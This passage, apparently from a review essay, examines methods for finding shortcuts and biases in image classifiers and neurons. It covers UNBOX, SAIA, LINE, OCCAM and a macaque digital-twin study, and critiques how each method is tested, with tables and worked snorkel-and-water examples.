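|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| LADDER | 92.4 | 93.1 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
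| B2T | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| UNBOX | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

Training with UNBOX's words raised accuracy for the worst group by 26 points on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 6 and 4 points, respectively, as often happens when training puts more emphasis on small groups. On CelebA, UNBOX did as well on the worst group as training with the true groups.

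### What the repaired classifiers show

Carnemolla and colleagues list UNBOX as a method that needs no data, which is true of finding the words but not of the repair. The repair needs the training photographs with their class labels, and it produces a new classifier. An outsider auditing a closed service could find "water" but couldn't carry out steps 5 and 6. They would have to report the word to the owner, perhaps with some photographs of ducks on grass that the service gets wrong.

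The classifier's owner has little reason to search with generated pictures, because two methods that use photographs, B2T and LADDER, did better than UNBOX on the worst group in Waterbirds. B2T takes keywords from captions of photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases from photographs on which the classifier has low confidence. UNBOX's repair results are therefore more useful as a test of the words it finds than as a reason to repair classifiers this way.

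B2T and DEXTER offer the fairest comparison for UNBOX's words, because all three methods use CLIP to find the groups and group DRO to train on them. UNBOX scored about two points lower than both on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it scored 0.4 points lower than B2T and 1.3 lower than DEXTER. These gaps are small for a method that has access only to the classifier's probabilities.

However, the test doesn't separate good words from roughly suitable ones very well. LADDER, B2T and DEXTER all did better on Waterbirds than group DRO did with the true groups, so differences of a few points probably depend on details of the training as well as the words. The words also only have to let CLIP separate wet backgrounds from wooded ones, so "lake" and "tree" might work as well as "water" and "branch".

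As with the caption test, a language model given only the class names might do as well, and Carnemolla and colleagues report no control for this. For CelebA, they don't report the words, so readers can't check whether the search found gender or something that often goes with it, such as long hair.

Ranking details by frequency creates a similar difficulty. A text-to-image model will often draw a duck on water, and LLaVA will list the water whether or not the classifier responded to it. "Beak" may be just as frequent. The program could compare each detail's frequency in high-scoring pictures with its frequency in other pictures from the same search. If "beak" appeared in 95% of both groups, the difference would be zero. If "water" appeared in 90% of the high-scoring pictures and 40% of the others, the difference would be 50 percentage points. This would remove details common to all the bird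 pictures, though "webbed feet" would still rightly rank highly for waterbirds.

### Classifiers with a known bias

For a stricter test, researchers can build the bias into a classifier themselves. Carnemolla and colleagues did this for DEXTER by training two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on a balanced set of faces and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

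DEXTER generated 50 pictures for each class, a vision-language model captioned them, and a second call wrote a report on possible biases. The same process was applied to the real training photographs. The two kinds of report were very similar, with similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.91 for the biased classifier's two classes and 0.85 and 0.91 for the unbiased classifier's, so a high score doesn't require a bias. Two reports on the faces of young adults would probably resemble each other anyway. People who knew how the training sets differed rated the reports 4 out of 5 on average, which is better evidence that the reports were reasonable.

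Li and colleagues tested SAIA on a much larger scale. They built 130 detectors with 18 types of built-in reliance, so that the right answer was known for each one. Every detector combines two existing models. The first, Grounding DINO, finds an object t, such as a bird, and gives it a score O_t(x). The second checks for an attribute i, such as a beach. The result for a picture x is

$$C_{t,i}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O_t(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O_t(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

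The number α sets the strength of the reliance. Suppose Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.80. With α = 0.9, a detector that relies on beaches returns 0.80 if the bird is on a beach and 0.08 if it is in a forest. With α = 0.5, the forest picture gets 0.40. Li and colleagues write that the score is multiplied by α, but this conflicts with their statement that a higher α means a stronger reliance. The examples here multiply the forest score by 1 − α instead, because that matches the second statement and fits their results.

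The attributes include the object's colour, material, setting or state, and the age or gender of the person with it. For example, one detector gives higher scores to red buses, and another to vases with flowers. SigLIP checks most attributes, and FairFace, a model that estimates age and gender, checks the rest. Thirty detectors reverse an age or gender stereotype. For example, an apron scores higher on a man, and a tie scores higher on a woman.

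### How well SAIA found the answer

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first was an agent, modeled on an earlier system called MAIA, that ran experiments but never tested its final conclusion. The second ran ten of these agents and kept the best conclusion. The third only described the highest-scoring photographs.

The main measure was predictiveness, the share of new pictures that scored high or low as the conclusion predicted. SAIA's predictiveness rose over its rounds of testing and revision and finished well above that of the alternatives for both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It came close to the predictiveness of the correct descriptions.

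This measure favours SAIA because it is almost the same test that SAIA uses to decide when to stop. In a second measure, which avoids this problem, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct description and two candidates, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning. With α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of the three alternatives between 59% and 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is a much smaller advantage than the predictiveness scores suggest.

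SAIA's scores were lower for the detectors that reversed a stereotype, although they still improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's existing biases may have limited what it tried. UNBOX probably has the same weakness. It could easily miss that a tie detector responds more strongly to ties worn by women if the language model kept proposing descriptions of businessmen.

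SAIA's successes on the detectors with two attributes seem to come from testing its conclusions, since the MAIA-style agent didn't find both attributes in any of the ten. But testing and revision didn't reduce the number of complete failures on the five detectors where either attribute was enough. SAIA and the MAIA-style agent each missed both attributes in three of those five.

SAIA also handled bad pictures fairly well. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of its prompts to the text-to-image model with blank text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, then ignored those pictures or changed its approach. UNBOX's language model couldn't do this because it receives no pictures.

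### Trying UNBOX on the same detectors

Nobody appears to have run UNBOX on SAIA's benchmark, which has known answers, unlike the snorkel and daisy examples. Full-length searches for all 130 detectors would take about 23 days on two H100s.

In their present form, the final words would probably do badly at revealing shortcuts. For the bird detector that relies on beaches, UNBOX would test "beach" by drawing a beach, most likely without a bird, and the detector would give it a low random score. "Gull" and "pelican", which the text-to-image model tends to draw by the sea, would then replace "beach". The auditor would get a list of seabirds and might conclude that the detector had trouble with sparrows.

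UNBOX's single-word tests can find water as a cue for the snorkel class because, according to Carnemolla and colleagues, the ResNet50 often responds to water without a snorkel. These tests are poorly suited to cues that matter only when the object is present. The full descriptions contain more information about such cues, since "a bird on a beach" could score well and "a bird in a forest" badly. To use that information, the program would have to test each word with the object included. An auditor who knows the class name could do this by testing "a bird on a beach" instead of "beach", which requires no more pictures.

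### Shortcuts in widely used models

The detectors in the benchmark are artificial, and each has a shortcut that is easy to name. Li and colleagues therefore also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the YOLOv8 object detector. According to SAIA, CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

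They then checked these conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. Each pair in the table gives the mean score with the attribute, then without it.

| Model and target | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

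Every difference is in the expected direction, which Li and colleagues take as strong support for their findings. The support is much stronger for YOLOv8 than for CLIP. YOLOv8's difference for pedestrians doubled on real photographs, from 0.21 to 0.42, and its difference for bikers, the earlier example, was also larger. For CLIP, all three differences shrank, and the one for wine glasses fell from 0.06 to 0.01. Without the number of photographs or the spread of their scores, it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.01 is more than chance.

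## What a high score does and does not show about the classifier

Suppose a search on the snorkel class ends with the description "a diver with a snorkel in clear blue water", and the classifier gives new pictures generated from it an average snorkel probability of 0.95. This shows that the description is sufficient for the snorkel label, at least in pictures from this text-to-image model.

A high score doesn't show whether the snorkel, the diver or the water produced the label, or whether any of them is necessary for it. An auditor usually cares most about reliance, which means whether changing the cue would change the classifier's labels on the photographs it actually receives. One high score is compatible with almost any degree of reliance.

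### Four kinds of picture

The auditor can separate the effect of the snorkel from that of the water by generating pictures with both, only the snorkel, only the water, and neither. The table gives invented mean probabilities for the snorkel class.

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| No snorkel | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The search found only the top left cell. Removing the water from those pictures lowers the probability by 0.65, and removing the snorkel lowers it by 0.35. Adding water to pictures with neither raises it by 0.59, and adding a snorkel raises it by 0.29. Water therefore affects this classifier's output about twice as much as the snorkel does, and a snorkel on dry land gets half the probability of water without a snorkel.

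Whether the two cues reinforce each other depends on the scale. Water adds slightly more probability with a snorkel present (0.65) than without one (0.59). In log-odds, it adds 3.8 with a snorkel and 5.0 without one, so each cue seems to add less when the other is present. Reporting all four figures is safer than reporting a single number for how the cues combine.

Other classifiers could give the same 0.95 for quite different reasons:

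| Classifier | Both | Snorkel only | Water only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the snorkel | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Relies on the water | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Needs both | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Accepts either | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

UNBOX's single-word tests could fill in the middle columns, but only if the generator adds nothing else that affects the score. Suppose one in five pictures of "water" also contains a snorkel. The classifier in the first row would then average about 0.21 on the "water" pictures instead of 0.02, and an auditor who never looked at them would conclude that water had some effect. A vision-language model could sort the pictures by what they show rather than by the prompts used to generate them.

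The dry pictures also need care, because they have to show something in place of the water. If every dry snorkel lies on a dining table, ImageNet's dining table class will take some of the probability, and the snorkel will look less important than it is. Several different dry settings would be better than one.

### How often the cue matters

The four probabilities still don't show how much harm the reliance on water does, because that depends on how many of the photographs show water. The first classifier gives snorkels a probability of 0.95 with water and 0.30 without it. If 90% of the snorkel photographs on a holiday website show water, the average probability for snorkels there is about 0.89. In a shop's catalogue where only 10% show water, it is about 0.37.

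The number of wrong labels depends even more on the photographs. Suppose the holiday website has 100,000 photographs, of which 5,000 show water without a snorkel and 100 show a snorkel. If 60% of the 5,000 get the snorkel label, the website gets 3,000 wrong labels and at most 100 right ones. The shop's catalogue may have almost no photographs of open water, so the same weakness would do little harm there.

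A search can't show how often each cue appears in practice, because the language model's descriptions determine which images are generated. To find out, the auditor needs a sample of photographs from where the classifier is used and a way to count how many contain each cue.

### Biased classifier or failed search

Carnemolla and colleagues argue that words far from the class name can be a good result. If a classifier associates the space bar class with typing, words about typing describe the classifier accurately, and a low similarity to the class name "may therefore indicate genuine model bias". That is true, but a failed search would also produce low similarity. No result could count against the method if close words are treated as success and distant words as a discovered bias.

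Carnemolla and colleagues' data could provide a rough check on whether bias causes UNBOX's words to miss the class name. On the ResNet50, the words seem to miss it for about 11 of the 30 classes, and half of the 30 have known misleading cues. If bias causes the misses, most of them should fall in that half. If the misses were unrelated to bias, there would be only about a 1% chance of nine or more of the 11 falling there. The paper doesn't report how the misses are split between the two halves.

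Even a lopsided breakdown would leave some doubt, though, since the generator may simply draw those 15 classes badly.

For a single class, the auditor needs a test that uses neither the class name nor the scores from the search. For example, the auditor can generate new images from the final words, preferably with a second text-to-image model, and score them with the classifier. If the new images for "typing" average 0.002 for the space bar class, the word was on the list by luck and the search failed. If they average 0.70, the classifier does respond to typing scenes.

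That would rule out a failed search, but it wouldn't show that the classifier relies on typing in real photographs. The classifier might label a generated typing scene as a space bar and still not use the hands in a photograph where the key fills the frame. To find out, the auditor has to change the cue in real photographs and see whether the probability changes.

### Removing the named object

Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for some of LINE's labels. They took Places365 photographs that strongly activated a neuron of a ResNet50 and asked Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image-editing model, to remove only the object that LINE had named. When the model removed the volcano from a photograph, the activation of the "volcano" neuron fell almost to zero. The same happened with a steam train. For a third neuron, altering or removing a barometer reduced the activation less completely.

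The appendix describes three photographs in which the object was still there after the edit, two for one neuron and one for another. For a third neuron, most of the edits worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. The editor also made unintended changes. Some edited pictures had a different resolution from the original, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that this alone lowered activations. They conclude that someone has to inspect the edits, and that a failure may come from a wrong label or a bad edit.

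The same doubt applies to the successes. The photographs were among those that activated the neuron most, so almost any change to them would probably lower the activation. A volcano also tends to fill much of its photograph, so removing it leaves a rather empty picture. The examples support the labels "volcano" and "steam train" but would be more convincing with a control.

A suitable control would have the same editor remove another object of similar size from the same photograph and return the result at the original resolution. If removing the volcano cut the activation by 95% and removing a large cloud cut it by 20%, most of the drop would be due to the volcano's removal. If removing the cloud cut it by 80%, there would be little support for the label.

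### Removing concepts from outside

Activations are out of reach for an auditor of a closed service, but removal works just as well with probabilities. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated the test using only the classifier's outputs. Several of them also worked on UNBOX. For each photograph, the program does the following:

1. Gemma 3, a vision-language model, names concepts in the photograph, with no fixed vocabulary.
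2. SAM3, a model that finds the pixels belonging to a named thing, marks the area of each concept. The program drops any concept that SAM3 can't find.
3. LaMa, a model that fills gaps in pictures, replaces one marked area at a time with plausible surroundings.
4. The classifier scores each edited photograph.

If ŷ is the class that the classifier originally predicted for photograph x, and x̃ₖ is the photograph without concept k, the drop in per cent is

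$$100 \times \frac{\max\left(0,\; f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k)\right)}{f_{\hat{y}}(x)}$$

In the first snorkel example, painting out the water would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.30, a drop of 68%. Painting out the snorkel would lower it to 0.60, a drop of 37%.

Russo and colleagues tested this on 15,380 photographs from Broden, a collection in which people marked objects, parts, materials and colours. For a ResNet50, removing a concept lowered the probability by 47% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each photograph lowered it by 94%. With CE-FAM, a competing method that uses the network's internal activations, the drops were 44% and 84%.

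The size of a concept is a problem here, as it was with the volcano. The comparison left out only concepts that covered at least 99% of the picture, so a concept could still fill most of a photograph. In an example report on the macaw class, "parrot" and "plumage" have very large drops, while "beak" and "eye" have very small ones. The report suggests that the classifier doesn't depend much on the beak or the eye. But painting out the parrot removes the beak, the eye and everything else about the bird, so it would be surprising if "parrot" didn't come first.

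Russo and colleagues conclude that the drops come from removing the concepts, not from visible traces of the editing. They base this on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, which was only 0.76 between the original and edited photographs on Broden. Their conclusion seems too strong. The measure compares whole collections, so it can stay low even if a smudge in one picture changes that picture's label. It also can't separate the effect of losing a beak from that of losing any patch of the same size. Painting out random patches of matching size would address both points.

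In a later experiment, they adjusted for size when ranking the concepts. They removed the three most influential concepts from each photograph and measured the accuracy of four CLIP models and SigLIP.

| Model | Original photographs | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69% | 23% | 11% | 7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 77% | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| SigLIP | 78% | 29% | 17% | 14% |

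Each model lost more than half of its accuracy when the first concept was removed, even though that concept was the least influential of the three. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP may spread its evidence over more of the picture, since it keeps more accuracy at the end. That is possible, but the difference is small compared with the accuracy that all the models lost.

For the volleyball class, one of SigLIP's core concepts was "youth". SAM3 can't mark youth separately from the young person, so the edit removes the player, the clothes and the pose together. The drop shows that the area matters, but "youth" is a guess about why. Testing whether age matters would require replacing the young player with an older one.

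### When removal misses a cue

Removing one cue at a time also fails to show what matters when either of two cues is enough. In the earlier example of a classifier that accepts either a snorkel or water, painting out the water lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, and so does painting out the snorkel. Each cue looks unimportant, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.01. UNBOX's single-word tests should find both cues easily, because "snorkel" and "water" each score 0.90 alone.

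The classifier that needs both cues has the opposite pattern. Each word alone scores only 0.05, so single-word tests could easily miss the cues, but painting either cue out of a photograph nearly eliminates the label. An auditor can tell these classifiers apart by both searching for words and removing things from photographs, which works better than doing either alone. Neither test requires access to the classifier's weights.

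The combination would also save some work. Gemma 3 names whatever is in a photograph, so the program has to test many concepts that don't matter. If UNBOX had already found "waves" and "reef" for the snorkel class, the auditor could start by removing those from photographs that the service labels as snorkels.

### Comparing a word with close alternatives

Another way to test a description is to change one part of it and keep the rest. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) bases a score for neuron labels on this idea. It compares a concept with its siblings, which are other concepts in the same broader category. A Pembroke corgi is a sibling of a golden retriever because both are dog breeds.

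Random comparison pictures make the test too easy. Suppose a neuron responds to golden retrievers and somebody has labelled it "Pembroke". If the comparison pictures show no dogs, both "Pembroke" and "golden retriever" may get a high score. Once the comparison includes other breeds, "Pembroke" should score lower than "golden retriever".

The language model Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) first names the concept's broader category and then five siblings. For each sibling, it writes two pairs of captions, with one caption in each pair for the concept and the other for the sibling. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo generates five pictures from each caption, for a total of 50 of the concept and 50 of its siblings. The score is calculated like CoSy's AUC, but with the siblings' pictures in place of the control photographs.

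The change helps detect labels that are too narrow, which CoSy tends to miss. If a neuron responds equally to all dogs, the label "golden retriever" would score close to 1 against random photographs but about 0.5 against other breeds. The auditor would then know that the breed doesn't matter.

The score depends on which siblings the language model chooses, and Hoang and colleagues describe two mistakes it makes. For "red sedans", it tended to give "cars" as the broader category, when they wanted sedans of a particular colour. Comparing red sedans with lorries would be too easy and would inflate the score. For "lines", it might offer "rectangles" as a sibling, but rectangles are made of lines, so the score would be too low. Worked examples in the instructions reduced both problems.

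Even a good sibling can differ from the concept in several ways at once. Hoang and colleagues' main example is a CLIP neuron they labelled "NFL team merchandise", with a score of 0.984. One caption describes an American football helmet, and another describes a collection of a jersey, hat and scarf. The caption for a sibling, tennis merchandise, describes a player in a stylish outfit. The neuron clearly responds more strongly to the first group, but it might be responding to helmets or to piles of clothing. A closer comparison would put a tennis logo on the same jersey, hat and scarf.

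For the output of a ResNet50 that stands for tench, a freshwater fish, Hoang and colleagues' method produced the description "people holding fish". The description came from the photographs that activated the output most, so it shows what those photographs have in common, but not whether the classifier uses the people. Comparing the scores of generated pictures of a tench on ice, a tench in somebody's hands and a loaf of bread in somebody's hands would give a much better idea of whether it does. This kind of comparison suits an auditor well, since it needs only the pictures and their scores.

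### Giving unrelated pictures the same chance

Some of a search's score comes from keeping the best of many attempts, and running the same search on unrelated material shows how much. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, a study of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They studied V1, an early visual area that responds to things like edges, and V4, a later area that responds to more complex combinations of shape, colour and texture.

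They used "digital twins" instead of living monkeys. These are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to a picture. For each neuron, they used the twin to select the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, with the strongest predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, had written a caption for each photograph, and it then summarised the 15 captions in a short description. Unlike UNBOX and LINE, this method didn't revise the description afterwards. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

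When a neuron had enough background activity for a decrease to show, they did the same with the 15 photographs that produced the weakest responses, to describe what suppresses it.

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to a small part of the visual field, so a picture can contain the right feature in the wrong place. Lad and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted each generated picture to find the strongest effect. This could have raised the response to any picture, so they did the same with random ones. The table shows the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold, which is set relative to each neuron's responses to natural photographs.

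| Neurons and threshold | Pictures from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 90th percentile | 99.5 | 33.2 |
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |

In the control, unrelated pictures pushed a third of V4 neurons above the 90th percentile, so this lowest threshold would have been misleading. They pushed none above the 99th percentile, where the descriptions still worked for most neurons, so adjusting the pictures can't explain the result.

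A high score doesn't show that every part of a description matters. If the description is "a glossy, round, eye-like shape surrounded by skin", comparison with random pictures can't tell us whether the neuron would respond without the skin. Lad and colleagues found that the pictures for one such neuron didn't show that it responds regardless of background colour. Pictures generated for other neurons would be a stricter control than random ones, because they would share the generator's style.

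That stricter control would take UNBOX almost no extra work. The classifier returns the probability of every class for every picture, so an auditor can compare the final words for one class with the final words for the other 29. If pictures made from "waves" get a snorkel probability of 0.05, and pictures made from the words for other classes typically get 0.0001, the word has a real connection with snorkels. If the "waves" pictures also get a seashore probability of 0.80, the connection is weak, and the auditor should probably look for something more specific.

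### Cues that are hard to put into words

All of these tests start with a cue that has already been proposed. The search can't propose a cue it has no words for, and the subtle patterns of foliage in Carnemolla and colleagues' howler monkey class may be an example.

The monkey study suggests that this limit is real but less strict than one might expect. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and to fine or coarse patterns, and descriptions of these features worked as well for activating V1 neurons as for V4 neurons. Suppression was harder to describe, and 43% of the V1 neurons tested had no description that brought their response below the 5th percentile. Lad and colleagues think language may not be precise enough to describe such features.

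They also point out that vision-language models are unreliable about the position, size and angle of a feature. Rotating and resizing the pictures partly corrected for this. UNBOX could also do this, for example with the horizontal bar class, which often responds to straight edges. Rotating and enlarging each picture before scoring it would take more queries but would not require generating more pictures, and it would show whether the angle of the edge matters more than the object.

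A description can score highly by naming an object that has a certain texture instead of the texture itself. For example, a neuron that responds to black spots might get the label "ladybug", because pictures of ladybugs would activate it strongly, and this label would mislead the reader. This limits what LINE's scores show about early layers, which mostly respond to colours and textures, even though its average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested. Contrasts help here, because testing the neuron on a plain red beetle and a spotted cup would soon show which feature mattered.

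### Cues far from where the search starts

For some cues, a good name exists but the search never finds it. This may have happened with a feature associated with bathing caps, to which LINE gave the weak label "graduation attire" and DEXTER gave the label "population". Both labels might fit rows of people seen from a distance, though that is only a guess. ImageNet has no class name for a crowd, and LINE's language model has to build on the highest-scoring names, so it might never have tried a word for one.

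The seat belt class has a similar problem. LINE gave the label "car mirror" to three of the five features that Zaigrajew and colleagues examined. DEXTER described those three as "field", "railway" and "park". Perhaps the features respond to different kinds of scenery seen from a car, and "car mirror" was the closest name on LINE's list. An auditor with only LINE's labels could not tell the three apart, but testing "a field through a car window" would be easy once somebody had thought of it.

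Medical and satellite images are harder still. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect both language models and generators to do poorly on them. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a classifier of chest X-rays relies on the tubes that very ill patients often have. If pictures of "a chest X-ray with a tube" get low scores, the classifier may not rely on tubes, or the generator may have produced images that don't look like X-rays. A high score would be hard to trust for the same reason. The hospital could avoid the generator by removing the tubes from real X-rays, but a specialist would have to mark the tubes and check the edits.

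### Several triggers and cues that lower the score

Most of these methods look for one good answer, so they have difficulty with an output that has several unrelated triggers. Hoang and colleagues deliberately look for a single theme. From the 50 photographs that activate a neuron most, they keep the 36 that most resemble each other and give those to GPT-4V, the model that names the concept. If 36 photographs showed pool tables and 14 showed barbells, GPT-4V would receive only the pool tables.

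They did this partly because GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the photographs had no obvious common theme. Such a refusal could be useful to an auditor, because it is a sign that one label won't be enough.

Running the search several times helps only if each run has a fair chance of finding the rarer trigger. If that chance is 20% per run and the runs are independent, five runs would miss it about a third of the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. The recall check on real photographs is a quicker way to look for it, because the photographs that fit none of the words may show it.

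UNBOX also searches only for cues that raise a probability, but a bias can also lower one. A classifier might recognise doctors well in most photographs but give a lower probability when the doctor uses a wheelchair. "Wheelchair" would never be among the best words for the doctor class. Lad and colleagues could look for suppressing features only in neurons with some background activity, and a similar limit applies to classifiers, because a picture that already scores 0.0001 can hardly score lower. To find such cues, the auditor would have to start from a description that scores well, such as "a doctor in a hospital corridor", and ask the language model for additions that lower the score while the doctor stays in the picture.
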